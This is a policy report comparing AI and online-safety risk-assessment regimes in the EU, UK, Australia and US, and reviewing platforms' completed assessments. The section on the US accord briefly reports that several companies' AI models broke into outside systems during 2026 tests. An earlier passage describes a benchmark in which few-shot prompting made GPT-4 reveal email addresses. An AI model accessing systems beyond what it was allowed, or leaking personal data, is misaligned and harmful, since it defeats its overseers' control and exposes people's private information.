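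CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It includes damage to property or the environment when that damage can affect people. The draft follows product safety principles and puts ISO 31000 in an informative annex.

The process starts with the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider then traces how a hazard could lead to a hazardous situation and then to harm. It estimates and evaluates each risk, tests the system, applies controls in a set order of preference, checks what risk remains, and keeps collecting information after the product is on sale.

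After judging each remaining risk, the provider judges the *overall residual risk*, a step with no equivalent in the Forum's framework or Ofcom's. Suppose an AI system that sorts emergency calls has ten independent ways to cause a serious injury, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, and the provider accepts each risk. The chance of at least one such injury in a year is about 1 in 100, which the provider may not accept. Under Ofcom's framework, providers grade the risk of each kind of illegal content but don't have to combine the grades.

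The draft also partly fills the gap in risk criteria. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. One maker of exam-marking software could accept a wrong grade for 1 pupil in 1,000 and a competitor could accept 1 in 100, and both could follow the process correctly. Outsiders could challenge a provider's figure, provided they or a regulator can see it. For fundamental rights, it may be hard to set any figure, and the draft has a separate annex on setting criteria for interfering with them.

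### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

A company that holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has persuaded an accredited body that it has a working system for managing AI. This has some value to customers, because a company that assigns responsibility, records its tests and investigates complaints is more likely to find faults. The certificate can also save work on legal compliance. Companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 can map the AI Act's obligations onto their existing system, according to *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a page from BSI, the British standards body, which sells the standard.

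But the certificate applies to the organisation, and the auditor doesn't certify that any one product is safe. A certified organisation's AI model could still leak personal data. Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite a public benchmark in which testers put email addresses into the context of GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, and tried to get the model to reveal them. It revealed none when it was shown no examples of a model giving out such information, but it revealed them in 51% of trials after one example and in 84% after three.

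A company with a certified management system might run only the easiest of these tests, record a leak rate of 0%, have the right manager sign the form and review the result every year. An auditor could find nothing wrong with the procedure, even though the model would still reveal customers' addresses to anyone who gave it a few examples. A more demanding auditor might ask why the company chose such a mild test, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum leak rate. Dhiman notes that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to the context, to contracts or to the law.

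The organisation also defines what its certificate covers. A company could certify the department that builds its customer service chatbot and leave out the one that builds its hiring software. Dhiman calls it "a category error" to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence of compliance with the law, and it is also a mistake to treat one as evidence of safety. A school buying an AI tutor would learn more from the tutor's own impact assessment and test results, including how hard the testers tried to make it fail, than from a certificate.

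## How the frameworks compare with legal duties

ISO certification is voluntary, but the law requires some risk assessments, and a single product may need several of these. The main duties come from the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act, the UK's Online Safety Act, and the industry codes and standards under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021.

### Four regimes on the same six points

| | Digital Services Act | UK Online Safety Act | EU AI Act | Australian codes and standards |
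|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Search services, and services where users share content with one another | Providers of high-risk AI systems (Article 9); some organisations that use them (Article 27) | Many kinds of online service |
| What they assess | Systemic risks from the service and how people use it | Illegal content, and harm to children who are likely to use the service | Risks from one AI system to health, safety and fundamental rights | The risk that people will use the service for seriously harmful material |
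| Who sets the risk level | The company, on its own scale | The company, with Ofcom's tables | The law decides which systems are high-risk; the provider judges the remaining risk | The company, unless the code or standard does it |
| What the public sees | The assessment, the measures, the audit report and the response to it | A summary, from services in two categories | An entry in an EU database, with a summary of the rights assessment from public bodies | Usually nothing from the assessment |
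| Who checks | An independent auditor every year, and the European Commission | Ofcom | Often the provider itself, sometimes an outside body; then national authorities or the EU's AI Office | The eSafety Commissioner |
| Highest fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and 7% or €35 million for banned practices, whichever is higher | A$49.5 million for a company, at 2025 values |

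The Digital Services Act is the strictest about outside checks and publication. Under Article 34, a large service must assess its risks every year and before it launches a function likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. Under Article 37, the service pays for a yearly independent audit and has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations. Article 42 gives it three months from receiving the audit report to publish the risk assessment, the measures, the audit report and its response, minus confidential details. The public therefore sees these assessments late; the first platforms assessed their risks in summer 2023, and most published the results in November 2024.

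The Online Safety Act requires a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment, a phrase already used in British workplace safety law. A provider can break this duty with a careless assessment even if no user has been harmed. Ofcom can make a provider pay for a report by an outside expert, but the Act doesn't require a yearly audit.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to manage risks throughout the system's life, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that deliver public services, and firms that use AI to score borrowers or price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they have to describe whom it could affect, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. A city council that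 screened job applicants with AI would have to do this, but a supermarket that used the same software would not.

In Australia, industry associations draft a code for each part of the industry, and the regulator, eSafety, registers the code if it provides adequate protection. If it doesn't, eSafety can write a binding standard instead. A social media company assesses the risk that people will use its service for material such as child abuse images or terrorist propaganda, and the result determines which of three risk tiers the service falls into. The company can skip the assessment by accepting the highest tier. If a company breaks a code, eSafety first directs it to comply, and the company faces a penalty if it ignores the direction.

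### The AI Act's new dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including Articles 9 and 27, and added a ban.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
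| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | – | 2 December 2026 |

The postponement's effects may last longer than 16 months. A high-risk system put on the market before the rules apply to it has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to do an Article 9 assessment, while a competitor launching an identical tool a month later would. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

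Two smaller changes affect Article 27. First, an organisation that has already done a data protection impact assessment can now refer to it, or copy the relevant parts, instead of writing them again. Second, for systems that the AI Office supervises, the amendment extends the Act's 3% fine to every applicable duty. Article 27 is missing from the Act's own list of duties that carry this fine, so member states set their own penalties for most organisations that ignore the article.

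### Tiers in the law or a company's own rating

The AI Act and the platform laws differ most in who decides how dangerous something is. The AI Act itself lists high-risk uses, including hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. A general chatbot is not on the list, however many people rely on it. The Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act require companies to assess how high each risk is on their own services.

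When a law lists the uses it regulates, the same duties apply to every developer of a listed use. The developer of a hiring tool knows its duties before it writes any code, and it can't avoid them by rating its own product as low-risk. The list also protects people who are unlikely to complain, such as job applicants who don't know that software rejected them.

Legislators can list only the dangers they know about, and changing the list takes time. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, did not specifically ban "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked. The apps then spread so widely that legislators amended it. The Digital Services Act already required large platforms to consider such images, because gender-based violence was one of the risk areas it covered.

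Self-assessment suits a service that changes every week, and the company usually has the best data. Its weakness is that the company has an interest in the grade, which is stronger when more depends on it. In the UK and Australia, a lower risk grade can mean fewer safety measures. Under the Digital Services Act, a service has the same assessment, audit and publication duties whatever grade it gives itself, so it gains less from a low one. A low grade still makes it easier to argue against an expensive measure.

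Under the AI Act, this temptation arises when providers decide whether their systems count as high-risk. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document this reasoning, register the system and show authorities the document on request. Providers also define a system's intended purpose. The European Union now excludes AI that serves only convenience or efficiency from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A machine's maker may therefore have a strong incentive to describe a sensor in the manual as saving energy rather than protecting workers.

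A better design probably combines fixed rules for well-understood dangers with self-assessment for the rest. Australia's standard for websites and apps partly does this. It puts duties directly on certain categories of service, including high-impact generative AI services, while other services must work out their own risk tier. Ofcom's conditions for grooming similarly set fixed rules within a system of self-assessment.

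### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The Digital Services Act does not define systemic risk. It lists four areas of risk in Article 34 and applies to services above a size threshold, so in practice the term means serious harm that a very large service can cause or spread.

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread through the products that other companies build on the model. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Hacker and colleagues contrast this vertical spread, from a model into the services built on it, with the horizontal spread of harm from user to user under the Digital Services Act.

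The word "specific" causes most of the difficulty, because few kinds of harm are unique to the newest models. Older models can also invent facts or help fraudsters. Hacker and colleagues conclude that a risk counts as specific if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. The table applies that reading to a few examples.

| Example | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
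| An AI search engine gives wrong voting dates | Yes, as a risk to elections | Doubtful, because newer models tend to make fewer such mistakes |
| An old image model produces sexual deepfakes on a huge platform | Yes | Probably not, because the model isn't among the most advanced |
| A new model helps experts design a pathogen | Only if the model is part of a large enough service | Yes |

False answers show how much the two meanings can differ. Hacker and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5 gave false information 40% of the time and GPT-4 29%. Under the AI Act, this fall makes it harder to call false answers a risk specific to advanced models. But if the newer model answered ten times as many questions, it would give about seven times as many false answers, and that total matters under the Digital Services Act.

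### Chatbots and search engines with AI answers

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The models behind ChatGPT can also carry systemic risk under the AI Act, so OpenAI has to deal with what "systemic risk" means in both laws. Google is in a similar position with AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in its search results.

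It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering the function that retrieves information but not the chat function. She adds that calling ChatGPT a platform would have brought protection from liability. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, find that the decision doesn't appear to separate the two functions. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which Article 34 also covers. If a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and it replies without searching the web, OpenAI may have to assess that risk under Vermeulen and Lemoine's reading but not under Stan's.

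Even under a narrow reading, Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the assessment to cover how ChatGPT chooses and ranks its sources, how this affects news publishers, and the advertising that OpenAI is introducing in Europe. Outside researchers can apply for data to check such effects, as the civil society group AlgorithmWatch is already doing for AI Overviews. The public may not see OpenAI's assessment until the spring of 2028 if the company uses the full year for its first audit and then the full three months to publish.

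The AI Act and the Digital Services Act overlap by design, and legislators have tried to limit duplicate work. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a model built into a very large platform or search engine is presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding duties through the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, unless significant risks appear that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. The 2026 amendment makes the platform assessment the "first point of entry" for such AI systems, though the AI Office can still investigate and penalise breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

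Hacker and colleagues argue that the presumption can work only if the company assesses the model and the search engine together. Even if the model makes few mistakes in tests and the search engine ranks pages well, the combination can put one wrong answer above every correct page. A company that assessed the two separately could miss this.

### A large platform adds an AI image generator

Suppose a social media platform has 60 million monthly users in the EU and more in the UK and Australia. It adds a tool that makes pictures from text and edits photographs, and people can post the results. The company trained the model itself. These are its main assessments:

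| Law | What the company owes | What it has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | A risk assessment before launch, if the tool is likely to have a critical impact | How the tool and the platform's feed together affect the four risk areas |
| UK Online Safety Act | Revised assessments of illegal content and of risks to children, before launch | A risk level for each kind of content |
| AI Act, ban | Evidence that the safeguards work | Whether they reliably prevent sexual images of real people and child abuse material |
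| AI Act, model rules | A systemic risk assessment, if the model is among the most advanced | Whether its capabilities create large-scale risks |
| Australian codes | A new assessment if the tool could change the service's tier; possibly direct duties if the tool has its own website | The tier and the measures that go with it |
| EU data protection law | A data protection impact assessment, if the use of people's photographs is likely to put their rights at high risk | Whether the company may process the photographs, and how |

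The company doesn't have to do an assessment under Article 9 or Article 27 of the AI Act, because generating images isn't a listed high-risk use. The tool that worries the public most may therefore be exempt from the Act's best-known risk assessment, although the ban still applies to it.

Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes a Commission source as saying that the conclusion about ChatGPT's status would have been different if it had been part of a social media service, as the chatbot Grok is part of X. An image generator inside a platform likewise belongs in that platform's assessment. Hacker and colleagues call Grok's mass production of sexual images on X a "nearly perfect example" of the risk from combining a model with a platform.

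The company can use much of the same evidence in every assessment. It needs to test its filters only once, provided the tests cover the languages and kinds of misuse it expects in each country. It can also reuse its data on complaints, the accuracy of its age checks and how fast images spread, as long as it can separate the figures by country and age. Tests for child abuse material need more care, because making such an image can be a crime even for a tester. The European Union allows for legitimate testing of this kind where national law provides a defence.

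The conclusions have to stay separate, because the laws ask different things about the same figures. Suppose testers try 10,000 times to undress a photograph of an adult and succeed 30 times, a rate of 0.3%. If users make 2 million such attempts a month, they will get about 6,000 sexual images. Suppose they post 1,000 of these on the platform and keep the rest. (All these numbers are invented.)

All 6,000 images matter for the AI Act's ban, including those that never leave a user's phone. The ban applies to a general-purpose tool if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the tool lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The law sets no acceptable failure rate, but the company would have to show that its filters match the state of the art and that it corrects the misuse it learns of. A 0.3% failure rate will be hard to defend if competitors' filters fail only 0.01% of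 the time.

The 1,000 images that people shared matter most for Ofcom's category of intimate image abuse, and the company has to work out how many of them involve UK users. The Digital Services Act also requires it to consider how far its recommender system spread them and whether women are leaving public debate as a result. The ban excludes cartoonish pictures, but the platform assessment could still cover a humiliating cartoon of a politician or a fake photograph of a burning polling station.

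A good result under one law doesn't establish compliance with another. A "medium" residual risk rating in the company's platform assessment doesn't make the tool lawful under the ban, and perfect nudity filters wouldn't address the risk to elections. The company can reuse its own evidence freely, but under the 2026 amendment, EU regulators may use information obtained under one of the two EU laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Without that agreement, a regulator could have to ask again for test results that colleagues already hold.

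The maximum fines also differ. For a company with worldwide revenue of €10 billion, all of it qualifying, the maximum would be €1 billion in the UK, €700 million for breaking the AI Act's ban, €600 million under the Digital Services Act and about €30 million in Australia. The two EU fines might not add up to €1.3 billion, because authorities must take into account fines for the same conduct and keep the total proportionate.

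### The White House Accord

The US has no general federal law requiring platforms and AI developers to carry out risk assessments. Instead, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

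The accord originally had no target dates. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force agreed on some with the signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team overseeing model safety, an outside auditor, and a published plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for these controls. It also aims to have independent board members meet by then to check whether it is keeping to the accord.

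The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. This danger is real, since several companies' models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, but it is much narrower than the risks a platform has to assess in Europe.

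Stan points out that the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company could hire one on 31 December, receive no report for two years, and still meet the deadline. The standards are also "internal", so an auditor may be checking a company against its own weak standard. Because the pledges are voluntary, a company that missed every date would owe no fine under the accord.

Google, Meta and OpenAI will soon have auditors in both Europe and the United States. In Europe, each company must publish the audit report on its largest services, but the American deadlines include no date for publishing one.

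## What reviews of completed assessments have found

Since late 2024, regulators and civil society groups have been able to read completed assessments from dozens of services. Most reviewers compared a company's document with the law or the guidance, and few could compare it with what was happening on the service. They can therefore show fairly easily that a company gave poor reasons for a low rating, but it is harder to show that the rating was wrong.

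### Ofcom's review of 104 records

In 2025 Ofcom requested assessment records from services it supervises and received 104. It announced the results that December in *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025). The law firm Katten reports in *New Year New Risk Assessment* that 72 of the records covered illegal content and 32 covered harm to children, and that specialist teams read over 10,000 pages.

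*What can we learn*, by Wiggin, another law firm, notes that Ofcom mostly chose the largest or riskiest services in each sector, so the sample was not random. An estimated 100,000 sites come under the Act, and the 72 illegal content records represent fewer than one in a thousand of them. The review is therefore a poor guide to how well a volunteer who runs a sports forum would assess risk.

Almost all the providers sent their records on time, many of the records were of high quality, and most identified the risk factors Ofcom expected. The problems were mainly in how providers used those factors.

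| Part of the assessment | What Ofcom found |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Many records didn't clearly show a separate assessment of each of the 17 kinds of illegal content then on the list |
| Features | Few providers worked out how their design made harm more likely; many listed encrypted messaging without looking closely at its effects |
| Controls | Surprisingly little information on whether controls worked; some providers assumed people used the service as intended |
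| Evidence | Too little use of complaints; large services seldom cited outside experts or the police, though some are known to work with them |
| Governance | 69 of the 104 records named no responsible person; many included no plan for keeping the assessment current |

Gaps in coverage can also leave providers without evidence. Providers often organised their risks by their own terms of service instead of Ofcom's list. A company whose rules don't mention coercive control probably doesn't count complaints about it, so it has no figures to use when rating that risk. Katten reports that evidence was often missing for such harms, including coercive behaviour, foreign interference and the proceeds of crime.

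A lack of evidence that controls work may be a more serious fault than a missing name, because neither Ofcom nor the provider can then know whether the provider's risk rating is right. A record without a name falls short of Ofcom's record-keeping guidance, but someone at the company may still have been in charge.

Too many providers also relied on the ages that users had entered. A service with a minimum age of 13 cannot identify 11-year-olds this way, because they have to give a false date of birth to sign up. Unless a provider has highly effective age checks, Ofcom expects it to be cautious when estimating how many children use its service and how young they are.

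One video game company did much better, and Ofcom used its assessment as an example of good practice. The company had moderation and user controls but still rated its service high risk for illegal hate speech, because of the size of the service and the number of reports from voice chat.

Ofcom told 11 providers that it had serious concerns, and asked five to reconsider their risk levels. All 11 sent a revised assessment or more information.

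### Ratings for suicide and self-harm

The sharpest criticism came from a charity named after Molly, a girl whose death it attributes to suicide and self-harm material online. Molly Rose Foundation's *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) points out that not one platform rated itself high risk for content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders in its children's assessment. The vast majority chose low for suicide and self-harm. Only one of the illegal content assessments gave a high rating for the offence of encouraging or assisting suicide. (The charity counts 34 children's assessments and 69 on illegal content, slightly different totals from Katten's 32 and 72.)

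The charity calls these ratings "simply not credible" and cites two pieces of research. In one, over 95% of the posts that Instagram and TikTok recommended to a 15-year-old's account contained harmful material about suicide, self-harm or intense depression. This is good evidence of how bad a feed can become, but it doesn't show how many children get such a feed.

The other is more useful for judging the ratings. More than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds, and almost half of the girls, had seen suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder content on six of the largest sites in the previous week. The sites' controls were already in place, so a company can't justify a low rating by saying its filters had dealt with the problem.

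This makes it likely that at least some large services rated themselves too low. It doesn't show which ones, because the figure combines six sites and most of the exposure could have come from two or three of them. The figure also depends on what counts as depression content, which could range from a friend's post about a bad week to instructions for self-harm. Some of the 34 assessments may also have covered services where a low rating was correct.

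The charity also argues that Ofcom "tacitly endorsed" most of the ratings by challenging so few. Ofcom has not said that it accepts them. It promised supervised providers individual feedback and threatened enforcement if they failed to improve. It also found that several providers with recommender systems hadn't explained how they deal with *cumulative exposure*, in which a child sees one distressing post after another, and made this a priority for 2026. Still, a company that wasn't asked to reconsider a low rating had little immediate reason to raise it.

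### Snapchat's revised assessment

Ofcom did challenge Snap, and the case shows how much a company's ratings can change under pressure. Ofcom's *Snap Inc’s compliance assurances to address concerns* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. Ofcom raised concerns about Snap's illegal content assessment for Snapchat.
2. Snap sent a revised version. Some kinds of illegal content still appeared to have no risk level, and Ofcom thought that other levels might not reflect how likely the content was.
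3. Ofcom told Snap that it was considering enforcement. Snap's senior managers promised a full revision.
4. Ofcom offered *compliance remediation*, a short final chance to fix the problems before a formal investigation.
5. On 1 December 2025, Snap submitted a version in which it had reassessed its rating for every harm it had identified. Ofcom closed the case on 15 January 2026.

The Molly Rose Foundation describes an unnamed major platform that rated itself low risk for every harm it analysed and was in remediation talks in December 2025. The platform was probably Snapchat, because Ofcom (2026) states that none of the other 10 platforms went through that process.

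Ofcom says its action led to "material changes" to Snapchat's risk ratings "across the board". At least some ratings must have gone up, because the new ones oblige Snap to adopt a broad range of safety measures. Ofcom attributes the changes to the threat of enforcement and not to any change in the app, which suggests that the earlier ratings depended heavily on how Snap had chosen to judge its risks. But Ofcom's account doesn't include the old or new levels, and closing the case was not a finding that the revised assessment complies with the Act.

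SCL's *Tech firms commit to stronger anti-grooming measures in response to Ofcom demands* reports that Snap's 2026 child safety commitments included all the anti-grooming measures in Ofcom's Codes. Snap's higher ratings may have contributed to these commitments. However, Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) lists Meta and Roblox as also making new commitments at the same time, and neither had gone through remediation.

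The file-sharing service Pixeldrain is a similar case. Ofcom became concerned about it after two services under investigation redirected their users there. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services*, the provider then reassessed its risk and introduced a form of hash matching to stop people sharing known images of child sexual abuse. An outsider can't tell whether the new assessment led to the hash matching or the provider did both because Ofcom was scrutinising it.

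### Fines for inadequate assessments

Ofcom has fined two providers that lacked a suitable assessment. One runs 4chan, an online discussion board. As Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records, the regulator asked for the board's illegal content assessment on 14 April 2025 and had received no reply by June. In August, 4chan sued Ofcom in a US court, according to Katten's *Lessons learnt from Ofcom’s first enforcement of the Online Safety Act*. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October for ignoring two information requests, and another £520,000 in March 2026:

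| Failure | Fine | Daily penalty if it continued |
|---|---|---|
| No suitable and sufficient risk assessment | £50,000 | £200 |
| No terms explaining how users are protected from illegal content | £20,000 | £100 |
| No effective age checks to keep children from pornography | £450,000 | £500 |

The daily penalties could run from 3 April until 1 June at the latest, so the missing assessment could cost 4chan about £62,000 and the missing age checks about £480,000.

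The other case concerns a suicide forum that has been linked to more than 130 deaths in the UK. *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026) reports that Ofcom fined the forum's provider £950,000. This single penalty covered several breaches, including failures to carry out a suitable risk assessment, remove illegal content quickly and have a proper complaints procedure.

Other companies can learn little from these fines about the likely penalty for a complete, on-time assessment that rates the risks too low. Snap's assessment is the closest case, and Ofcom did not fine the company.

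### The second round of UK assessments

On 1 April 2026 Ofcom ordered 30 providers to submit more than 70 assessments for 43 services by 31 July, according to its *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026). Ofcom does not appear to have published the results by early December.

When it does, the totals will be hard to compare with those from 2025 because they will cover a different group of services. Suppose that 60 of the first 100 records and 20 of the next 70 lack a named responsible person (invented figures). The share would fall from 60% to 29%, but this could happen without any company improving if Ofcom had asked fewer of the worst ones the second time. A fair comparison would include only the services that took part in both rounds.

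### What reviewers found in the EU reports

ECNL read reports from 2023 to 2025 by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. It concentrated on risks to fundamental rights and compared the reports with recommendations it had developed with the digital rights group Access Now. Because this standard is partly ECNL's own, a report could satisfy the law and still fall short of it.

It found that the reports had become easier to read but their content had not meaningfully improved. Most first-round reports had no separate section on fundamental rights, but by the third round all except YouTube's had one. None covered every right in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and ECNL found no serious assessment of how the platforms' own systems affect privacy. YouTube, for example, discussed other parties' access to its data but not the effects of its own profiling for advertisements.

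ECNL quotes nearly identical passages on moderation from Facebook's and Instagram's 2025 reports. Both list ways moderation could harm free expression, such as removing posts that break no rules, but neither includes how often this happened. Because the same list fits both services, readers learn very little about either one.

Consultation was also hard to trace. The outside bodies X listed as having consulted were mostly governments and law enforcement authorities. Facebook named the topics on which it had received feedback, such as women's safety, but did not say what the feedback was or what it had changed as a result.

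The language gaps are easier to check because the platforms publish their staffing figures. X had no moderators for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages, and several platforms had none for Maltese or Irish. ECNL found little analysis of how these staffing levels affect users.

The Knight Georgetown Institute reviewed a wider group, the 19 services that published their first reports in late 2024. It welcomed the reports as the first in which major platforms described how they may contribute to systemic risks, but found that many concentrated on what users post and neglected the platforms' own design. Snap, for example, spent seven pages on physical and mental wellbeing without considering how disappearing messages, its map of users' locations, or a feature that recommended adults to minors might contribute to harm.

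YouTube considered whether its design could contribute to behavioural addiction in children, but it listed its screen-time tools without showing whether they reduced that risk.

Both reviews found that the assessments lacked evidence, although they asked different questions and covered different rounds. ECNL adds that European Commission investigations, including one into TikTok, have found similar gaps in methods and evidence.

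### Moderation during the 2024 European elections

Researchers can also compare what platforms wrote about a risk with what they did about it. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to send a statement of reasons to a public database each time they moderate content. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion of these statements from eight platforms, although their figures for each platform add up to only about 1.33 billion. The statements covered March to October 2024, a period that included the European Parliament elections of 6 to 9 June.

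They first used the platforms' risk reports to judge how much the elections mattered to each one. The elections mattered least to Pinterest and LinkedIn, since both describe their users as uninterested in politics. Snapchat, TikTok and X were in the middle. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube faced the highest risks and reported the most measures. If those measures included a lot of extra moderation, one would expect more moderation actions around the vote, or faster ones.

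The changes were small. On most platforms, the number of actions grew somewhat faster in the weeks after the vote than before it, especially on Facebook. Facebook also became quicker to act, while Pinterest became slower. Tessa and colleagues then looked for a later wave of action against posts from the election period and found none.

They also examined the biggest spikes in activity. YouTube's came on 30 September, when it acted against fraudulent advertisements, and LinkedIn's on 8 May, when it removed fake job offers. TikTok suspended a large number of accounts on 10 May, but its stated reasons were too general to show whether the suspensions were related to the elections.

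These results are a good reason to doubt that platforms increased moderation much for the elections, but the platforms may have taken other measures. A panel that tells people where to vote, for example, would not appear in such data because it removes nothing. Some of the data are also doubtful. X reported no delay between publication and moderation for any of its actions, which is hard to believe of any large platform. Tessa and colleagues acknowledge that the design of the database may have hidden real changes.

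### Why ratings come out low

Several explanations fit the low ratings, and the evidence for them varies.

| Explanation | What reviewers have shown | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Some providers lacked specific evidence to justify a lower rating | How many ratings would rise with better data |
| Costly measures | A higher rating can oblige a UK provider to do more | That companies chose lower ratings to avoid the cost |
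| Self-assessment | Providers set their own levels and often gave weak reasons for low ones | That outside assessors would have rated the same services higher |
| Legal exposure | Internal documents about harm to minors have emerged in US lawsuits | That fear of lawsuits affected any rating |

Missing data is the best supported explanation, and it doesn't require bad faith. Wiggin notes that game companies often know less about their users than social media or dating services do, so they find it hard to judge how badly a harm affects those users. But companies also choose how much data to collect, and one that benefits from a low rating has little reason to pay for a survey that might raise it.

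Legal exposure is a plausible explanation, but it has the least direct evidence. A bereaved family's lawyer could use a sentence such as "we are high risk for suicide content" against the company. The same sentence could also protect the company later if the company had acted on the finding and kept a record of its actions.

Comparing the same company's ratings in the UK and the EU could help separate these explanations, because only the UK duties depend on the rating. If companies consistently rated the same harm lower in the UK on the same evidence, the cost of the measures would be a likely reason. The comparison would need care because the scales differ and a service may have different users in each place.

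### The companies' side and the case for gradual improvement

The companies had some good reasons for a weak first attempt. Ofcom published its guidance on 16 December 2024, and existing services had until 16 March 2025 to assess 17 kinds of illegal content with a new method. In the EU, the Commission gave companies no formal guidance on how to carry out their assessments, and the Knight Georgetown Institute attributes part of the assessments' inconsistency to this.

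A company can also argue that too much detail about its controls in a public report would help offenders avoid them. This could excuse some vagueness in the EU reports, but it hardly excuses vagueness in the records that companies sent to Ofcom.

Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, defended the regulator's approach before MPs in October 2026, in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). He said Ofcom had to write codes before it could measure companies against them. He described a "continuum of enforcement" that runs from early talks to fines, and wanted people to judge enforcement by whether users are safer, not by days in court. Court cases are also expensive and uncertain. Cheshire told the committee that Meta had sued Ofcom three times and was still engaging with it.

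The cases of Snapchat and 4chan give this argument some support. Engagement with Snap led to a substantially revised assessment within nine months of Ofcom starting its enforcement programme. 4chan still had no suitable assessment after 11 months of requests and formal action. But the two companies are very different, since Snap was willing to cooperate and 4chan disputed Ofcom's authority in court. Snap also made its major revision only after Ofcom threatened enforcement, so its case is as much evidence for credible threats as for patience.

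The Molly Rose Foundation objects that relying on private discussions signals to companies that Ofcom is reluctant to act. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former minister who helped shape the Act, makes a related complaint in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), an uncorrected transcript from November. He argues that the Act allows for more action than Ofcom is prepared to take. In the same session, the legal scholar Lorna Woods warns that replacing the whole system now would discourage companies from complying with the present one.

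Gradual improvement is reasonable for poor records, such as a missing name or confusing headings. It is harder to justify when a wrong rating means a safety measure is left out, because users go without that protection while discussions continue. Ofcom could allow a year to correct paperwork but only a few weeks to correct a rating that clearly conflicts with the evidence.

### Proposed repairs

Most proposals would make companies show more of their reasoning. ECNL wants platforms to list every fundamental right they may affect, describe what happened to each during the year, and support their severity and likelihood ratings with evidence. It also wants the Commission to specify which data platforms must disclose. Ofcom wants providers to explain how each control reduces each kind of harm, because a filter that works against known abuse images may do nothing about grooming.

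Giving researchers better access to data would also help, but ECNL doubts it would be enough. Few civil society groups have the skills to analyse the data, platforms often delay or refuse requests, and even making a request takes experience and technical resources. Publishing the evidence in the assessment would spare outsiders much of this work.

The Knight Georgetown Institute proposes that platforms, researchers, civil society and governments choose common measures of harm together. It also suggests looking at the goals that companies set for their product teams. If the team responsible for friend suggestions has to increase new connections by 10%, and the safety team has to reduce contact between adults and children, an assessor should ask which goal takes priority when they conflict. Few companies would volunteer this information, but it might be a better guide to future risk than a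 list of existing controls.

For companies with little data, Wiggin suggests player surveys, focus groups and outside market research. These would be fairly cheap for a large game company and could replace the assumption that players are safe if no harm has been reported.

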